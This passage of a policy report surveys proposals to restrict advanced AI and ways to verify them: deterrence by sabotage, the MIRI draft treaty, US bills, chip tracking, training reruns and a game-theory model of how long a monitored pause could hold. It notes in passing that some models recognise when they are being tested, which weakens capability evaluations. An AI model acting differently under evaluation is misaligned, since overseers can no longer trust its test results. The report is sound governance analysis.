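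Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They propose deterrence instead, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that tried to build superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable the project, whether they feared that it would succeed or that its makers would lose control. The rivals could start with spying and hidden sabotage, such as corrupting a training run so that the model performs poorly. They could then openly attack the data centre's power or cooling, and as a last resort destroy the data centre with missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think that the AI superpowers are already in this position, and that states need only recognise it.

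A great advantage of deterrence is that it does not require states to trust each other or sign anything. Data centres are also hard to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building one underground could take three to five times as long as usual.

But deterrence could fail in several ways. As *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes, each side must know enough about the other's projects and be able to sabotage them. *Against racing to AGI* adds that if labs became secure against hacking and spies, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. It is also unclear when to attack, because AI improves step by step. A government might attack an ordinary commercial project by mistake or wait until too late. Destroying a data centre also leaves its owners' knowledge intact.

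Hendrycks and colleagues try to reduce these dangers with agreed escalation steps, remote data centres, inspections and formal understandings not to build fortified sites. Several of these are effectively arms control agreements. They object that states would break a moratorium unless someone threatened force, and MIRI's draft contains that threat. Force might therefore be necessary under both proposals, which differ on whether states should first write down what would provoke it. Writing it down seems safer, because a government that knows which actions would provoke force can avoid them.

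### Objections and replies

The most common objection to such a treaty is that honest states would stop developing advanced AI while cheats carried on. Scher and colleagues reply that cheating would be irrational, because uncontrolled superintelligence would kill the cheats too. That argument persuades only people who already accept the danger, and a reckless government may not. They also reply that members would find and stop any secret project, but this depends on how well inspectors can check compliance.

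A state that cheated openly might be harder to handle. By the draft's figures, 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 operations in under three hours, and a run a hundred times larger in less than two weeks. One run is probably not enough to produce superintelligence, but the other members might have little time to act. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the chips and the factories could extend that time to a decade or more, but they keep both so that people can go on using today's AI.

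Any pact between the two governments could concentrate power, and the danger is greater here because their officials would also track who works on AI and what they work on. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. The comparison is fair if superintelligence is coming soon and its makers can control it. Someone who doubts either point would see a large increase in state power for a small gain in safety. Giving other states votes and having independent reviewers examine how governments treat researchers would reduce the danger, and the draft's requirement that both powers consent need not rule out either measure.

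Limits would also delay benefits, such as new medicines. The draft would keep existing models running and exempt many specialised systems, but it acknowledges that the world would forgo valuable capabilities. A slowdown would sacrifice less than a halt. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) describes the future under Plan A as faster than any period in human history, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. Semafor quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, as saying that its members are "not exactly de-growthers". Their forecast may be wrong, but if AI is powerful enough to need a treaty, even slower development should bring large gains.

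The draft was inspired by *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds that the book's case for a treaty, and for adopting one now, is much less complete than its case for the danger itself. Scher and colleagues supply part of the missing argument. They say that once a model can do AI research, governments must control how people run models as well as how they train them, which requires more intrusive monitoring. In August 2025 they thought existing models were probably not capable enough for this to matter much. AI now does a growing share of the research at leading labs, so by their reasoning the draft already needs stricter rules on use.

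American politics is the most immediate obstacle. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would pause advanced AI in the United States until a new federal agency had written rules. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any AI that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is much broader than MIRI's definition and would cover what most people call AGI. Violations could lead to up to 20 years in prison or the dissolution of a company. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence.

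*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that has struggled to pass much weaker rules. It has some support inside the industry, including from a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that the bill comes amid calls from industry and government for a pause on the most advanced AI. Donald Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, even from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

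Opponents can also object that the bill would stop American labs before China had agreed to anything. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would give the nearest Chinese company about six months to catch up. Supporters could reply that a country that already has a law and an agency can make more believable promises abroad. Both points have merit, and Congress could address both by passing the law now and delaying the pause until China accepts a matching one.

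A treaty would also need the votes of two-thirds of the US Senate. Even if it passed, Chinese negotiators might doubt that it would last. The United States left the Paris climate agreement, rejoined it, and gave notice again four years later, according to Finke's survey of earlier agreements. A treaty would be more durable if leaving it required both countries to dismantle their data centres, but the difficulty of leaving would also make it harder to get through the Senate.

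## Could compliance with limits on advanced AI be verified?

A cap on training would reassure a rival only if the rival could check it. Inspectors would need to know where the AI chips are, what the chips are running and what researchers are working on. They could find most large data centres with existing methods. It is much harder to find a small hidden one or to prove what a data centre is computing, and most of the technology that would help is years from use.

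The table draws on two surveys that rate verification methods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) grades 20 hardware mechanisms from deployable to speculative. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks on large-scale computing.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
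| Chip register and factory records | Where new chips go | Needs engineering but no new science | Misses chips already sold |
| Satellite images and electricity data | Large data centres | Works today | Weak for small sites |
| Signals that locate a chip | Roughly where a chip is | Needs engineering | Chip designers must cooperate |
| Site inspections | How many chips a site has | Work today | Costly, and may expose secrets |
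| Patterns of power and network use | Whether chips are probably training a model | Work with an honest operator | Untested against cheating |
| Reruns of declared training | Whether a run matched its description | Need research | No secure, efficient version yet |
| Meters and off-switches in chips | How much a chip has computed, with a way to stop it | 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 more to spread | Each side must trust the chip's maker |
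| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret sites and research | Work today | Depend on people's honesty and courage |

### How many chips a forbidden run needs

The length of a training run depends on the number of chips, their speed and how much of that speed the run uses. Suppose a treaty bans runs above 10^26 operations, and a company has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second. Chips often wait for data from one another, so the run uses only 40% of their speed.

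1. Together the chips perform 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 useful operations a second.
2. Dividing 10^26 by 4 × 10^19 gives 2.5 million seconds.
3. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the run takes about 29 days.

A training run on 10,000 chips would take ten times as long as one on 100,000. Inspectors who visited every site twice a year could therefore catch the smaller run before it finished, but they might reach the larger cluster months after it had broken the limit. The timing also depends on how the parties count operations. Nvidia's H100 chips work about twice as fast with less precise numbers, and at that speed the larger cluster would need two weeks to reach the limit.

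A fixed limit on compute becomes less effective as algorithms improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of two to six each year. The table uses both ends of that range.

| Chips | Run of 10^26 operations today | Same ability in two years, at 2× a year | Same ability in two years, at 6× a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
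| 100,000 | 29 days | 7 days | 19 hours |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 72 days | 8 days |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 2 years | 80 days |
| 100 | 79 years | 20 years | 2.2 years |

At the faster rate, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations today would take only 2.8 × 10^24 operations in two years. The parties would have to lower the limit that far to keep banning equally capable models, and inspectors would then have to look for much smaller clusters.

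Nobody knows how quickly the limit would need to fall. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates ranging from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models trained with similar amounts of compute and found yearly gains that differed by a factor of 16. Small clusters may gain less than these figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two innovations account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023, and that both help more as training runs get larger. A treaty would need a procedure for revising its limit, because any schedule fixed in advance would probably be wrong.

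### Finding the chips

New chips are the easiest to track. Koopmanschap and Barten point out in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips and that only three companies make the fast memory they need. Inspectors at those factories could register each chip and record every transfer until it reached a declared data centre. If a factory refused to cooperate, governments could cut off its supplies.

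Governments would also have to find the chips that companies have already sold. Most of these chips have well-known owners. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the compute it tracks at the end of 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to match 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to an owner, and they expect that investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest. A million chips in one place could finish the 10^26 run in three days, but they would draw about a gigawatt, the output of a large power station, so the danger is that a state could hide a fraction of them.

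Satellites are good at detecting data centres with at least about 10,000 H100 chips. A site of that size uses 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for such a small building. In one test, an automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, though four is a tiny sample. Electricity records stop being useful at a similar size. Inspectors could visit the 335 to 1,325 known data centres above 10 megawatts, but there are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

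Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites would be the first check to fail if the compute limit were lowered. Using public research, they cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though intelligence agencies may be able to do better. For now, 10,000 hidden chips would need most of a year to exceed a limit of 10^26 operations. If the compute needed to train a given model fell sixfold each year, then after two years the same chips could match today's 10^26 model in about a week.

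Chips could also help report their own location. A trusted server sends a coded message to a chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in Beijing. The reply doesn't identify the building, so CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* recommends combining these signals with physical inspections. It also warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. Ansari cites an estimate that a software version with several dozen servers would cost under $1 million over several years, while CSET calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial".

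The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some form of location check on chips to stop smuggling. The chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

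Even if the technology works, China may not accept it from an American company. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes a report that China's internet regulator had called in Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips could reveal their location and be shut down remotely. A treaty might require both features. They would be acceptable only if both countries could inspect the design and a rule barred either from shutting down the other's chips unilaterally.

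### Checking what the chips are running

Inspectors who know where the AI chips are can count them and use cameras to check whether anyone removes or alters them. But *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors can't distinguish permitted from forbidden computing by its physical traces. Uranium for a bomb is measurably more enriched than fuel for a power station, whereas the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions and train a banned model on the same day.

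Training tends to have a recognisable pattern of power use and network traffic. Ansari cites classifiers that identified it with 95% accuracy, but the operators in those tests were not trying to evade detection. Even that accuracy would produce many false alarms. If 10 of 10,000 jobs broke the rules and the classifier misjudged 5% of both compliant and non-compliant jobs, it would flag about 500 compliant jobs along with nine or ten violations. Such tools are therefore better for deciding where to look than for accusing a government of cheating.

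A more convincing method is to repeat parts of a declared training run:

1. During training, the lab regularly saves a copy of the model and records which data it used.
2. It gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the model, but the lab can't swap the copy later without a mismatch.
3. Inspectors choose some stretches of the run at random.
4. A small cluster that both sides trust repeats those stretches, and inspectors compare the results with the fingerprints.
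5. Inspectors add up all the declared work and compare it with what the site's chips could have done.

If a lab had faked 5% of the stretches and each check reliably exposed a fake, 60 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The last step guards against a second, undeclared run. A declared run of 10^25 operations would take the 100,000 chips in the earlier example only about three days, so the lab would have to account for the rest of the month. The method is not ready, because researchers still need ways to spot data and code designed to pass the rerun.

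Meters inside the chips could eventually make verification easier. The H100 already has counters for its operations, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and a determined owner could probably tamper with them. Its security features also can't yet be used to verify work that spans many chips, as frontier training does. Ansari thinks governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident, since no device can withstand a state with unlimited physical access. Nuclear inspectors similarly seal containers so that a broken seal gives them a reason to investigate.

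Equipment outside the chips may be ready sooner, because inspectors could add some versions to existing data centres. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Two use equipment of this kind, with devices that would copy the traffic between chips and sensors that would measure power use. The other four are security features in the chips, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If all six were independent and each had an even chance of catching a violation, they would all miss it less than 2% of the time. In practice, a government that controlled a site and its staff could weaken several layers at once. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

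If every other check fails, inspectors can ask the owner to switch the chips off and then confirm that they have no power. This is reliable, but the owner earns nothing from the chips while they are off.

### What researchers are doing

A limit on compute lasts longer if governments also restrict research into better algorithms, as the MIRI draft would. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking such restrictions, in four groups.

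| Target | Mechanisms, in Scher's order of priority |
| --- | --- |
| Secret projects (8) | Whistleblowers; intelligence on known targets; intelligence to find unknown ones; interviews; international search warrants; leaders' public support for compliance; lie detection; sting operations |
| Declared organisations (12) | AI review of code; resident auditors; monitoring of staff computers; checks on chip design software; checks on chip factories; signed statements by staff; review of research plans; review before publication; training for researchers; record-keeping; tests for unexplained gains in ability; secure workplaces |
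| Declared chips (5) | Review of training for new methods; monitoring of what models are asked and answer; review of training data; monitoring for forbidden experiments; chips that run only approved models |
| Spread of dangerous technology (3) | Preventing AI that can do AI research; preventing its spread; protecting algorithms and data |

Five of these, including researcher training and the whole last group, are not strictly checks, but they could still give a rival more confidence.

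Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering are the most effective ways to find secret projects. For declared organisations, he prefers automated review of code and of what people ask AI models to do. He also values reviewing new training methods, because a secret project might discover a better algorithm using a few chips and then need a large monitored cluster to exploit it.

Signed statements are easy to obtain but are among the weakest ways to verify compliance, because a competent cheat would sign them too. Lie detectors have not been shown to be reliable for screening, though a suspicious result could prompt further investigation. Chips that run only approved models would resemble the digital locks on films and music, which have a poor record of preventing copying. Tests for unexplained gains in a model's ability are also inconclusive, because researchers can't predict that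 ability precisely and some models recognise when they are being tested.

Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier research, few enough for inspectors to conduct interviews and outreach. Prison sentences and social stigma would deter many of them. He guesses that forbidden research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level.

Rewards could encourage more insiders to report violations. A US financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests also offering asylum to informants and their families. If each member of a secret project independently had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 200 people would have an 87% chance of being exposed that year, while one with 20 people would have an 18% chance.

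AI could undermine reports from insiders, the best mechanism on the list, because a secret project needs fewer people as AI systems do more of the research. About half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models needed less computing capacity than eight H100 chips to develop, and Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would still benefit from more chips. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem and is unsure how easily governments could verify research limits.

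Some of these mechanisms could do serious harm. A government could use monitoring of researchers' computers to find dissidents, or falsely claim that a rival company's legitimate work is forbidden. Scher acknowledges this risk and considers whistleblower channels among the least intrusive options. Monitoring staff would be especially hard to justify in a country without independent courts.

### Protecting secrets during inspections

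Inspections of AI sites could expose military secrets or let someone steal a model. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Barnett argues that it would be much easier to prevent a dangerous model from being trained than to contain it afterwards, since nobody can be sure of finding every copy.

Inspectors can often check compliance without seeing secret information. An automated code review could report only whether a program broke a rule, and a person would look further only if it did. Training could be rerun on a cluster that experts from both countries had secured. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a gateway that would record a cluster's traffic for later checks, and whose design neither side would have to take on trust. When inspectors interview a researcher, an official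 from the researcher's own country could be present.

Commercial secrets are probably easier to protect this way than military ones. A company mainly needs to keep its model, data and code from competitors. An army may also want to hide where its computers are, how many it has and when they are busy, and an inspection could reveal all of that before anyone examined the software. Barnett expects governments may refuse to let others track chips in sensitive military data centres. As a compromise, the owner could switch off any chips that inspectors could not monitor and let them confirm only that the power was off, but an army that relied on those chips would be unlikely to agree.

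### Counting hardware and checking use

Inspectors can check a limit on hardware by counting and measuring. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can confirm independently, and that no comparable method can show in advance how an AI system will behave.

A rule that a person must approve each target before a drone attacks would be hard to verify. An inspector could measure the drone's range, weigh its warhead and identify its processor, but none of this would show whether its software will wait for approval in battle. A secure log might prove that an operator pressed a button, but not that the operator understood the situation. The army would also be unlikely to hand over such logs during a war, when they would matter most. And since states disagree about how much human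 control is enough, two inspectors could watch the same recording and disagree about whether the drone's use complied with the rule.

Secure hardware might eventually help verify compliance. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that devices inside drones could one day give guarantees about how the drones make decisions, but calls the idea "still quite speculative". An army would have to fit its weapons with a device that its rival had vetted, and would worry that the device could disable them.

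Negotiators can partly avoid the problem by choosing rules that correspond to a weapon's physical features. For instance, a limit on how long a weapon may search for targets is easier to check if the weapon's battery lasts only half an hour. For other rules, states would have to rely on one another's published procedures and on investigations after an attack. That evidence might support a norm among states that already trust each other, but it would do little to reassure enemies.

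Limits on how people use civilian models face a similar difficulty. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Verifying a ban on training such a model therefore involves monitoring a limited number of large sites, while verifying a ban on using it for a particular purpose could require monitoring almost every small cluster.

### How long monitoring could sustain a pause

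Inspectors must detect cheating early enough for the other side to respond, and they have less time to do so as stocks of chips grow. In Gan's main example, a pause can last at most 19 months, a limit that comes from comparing the cost of detecting cheating in time with what each country gains from the pause.

In the model, the follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. Learning from the leader closes about 11% of the capability gap each month. It supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first but less as the gap closes, so catching up takes longer than the follower's six-month lag. Compute doubles every six months, but quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year.

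Gan then assigns values to the outcomes. Each country gets 2.5 from a mutual pause before paying for monitoring, 1.0 from a race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other side doesn't respond in time. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the other side resumes racing and both get 1.0. If the probability of catching it in time is p, cheating is worth an average of 1.0p + 3.2(1 − p), which equals the 2.5 from a pause when p is about 32%. Keeping p at 32% costs more when inspectors have less time to discover the cheating.

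| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

Each country values a pause 1.5 more than a race, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring, and the cost passes that limit just before month 19. This much monitoring would deter cheating, but a follower that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. A government that would accept no more than a 10% chance that cheating would succeed would need six times as much monitoring from the first day, at a cost of about 5.2.

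Several changes move the date:

- If the leader needs one month to restart after it discovers cheating, the pause can hold until month 14.8. If it needs two, the limit is month 10.9.
- If compute doubles every three months, the limit is also month 10.9.
- If the follower also commits to as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors can verify this, the pause becomes more valuable and can hold until month 25.5.
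- If the follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes 2.7 times as much monitoring, and no pause is possible unless monitoring becomes cheaper.

Gan acknowledges having no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control in these payoffs. Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that even a temporary lead is decisive. The assumption about temporary leads matters greatly because, in the main example, a follower that cheated from the start would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still finish first after restarting on schedule at month 36. A government that cared only about who finished first would have less reason to fear cheating. With the much higher risks of catastrophe in the underlying scenario, racing would be so dangerous that the leader's threat to restart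 would not be believable until month 6.1, and the pause could hold only from then until month 10.4.

A rule that inspectors must detect cheating within ten months would be adequate at the start of Gan's pause but too slow a year later, when the follower could catch up in 8.6 months. A treaty would therefore need increasingly frequent inspections, a shorter pause or a freeze on new chips. Postponing an agreement could also make it harder to keep, if China's compute moves closer to America's in the meantime. But Ansari cites estimates that meters in chips would take five and a half to eight years to develop and spread. Governments that want them would have to start work long before they sign anything, and a first agreement would have to rely mainly on inspectors, equipment outside the chips and people willing to report violations.
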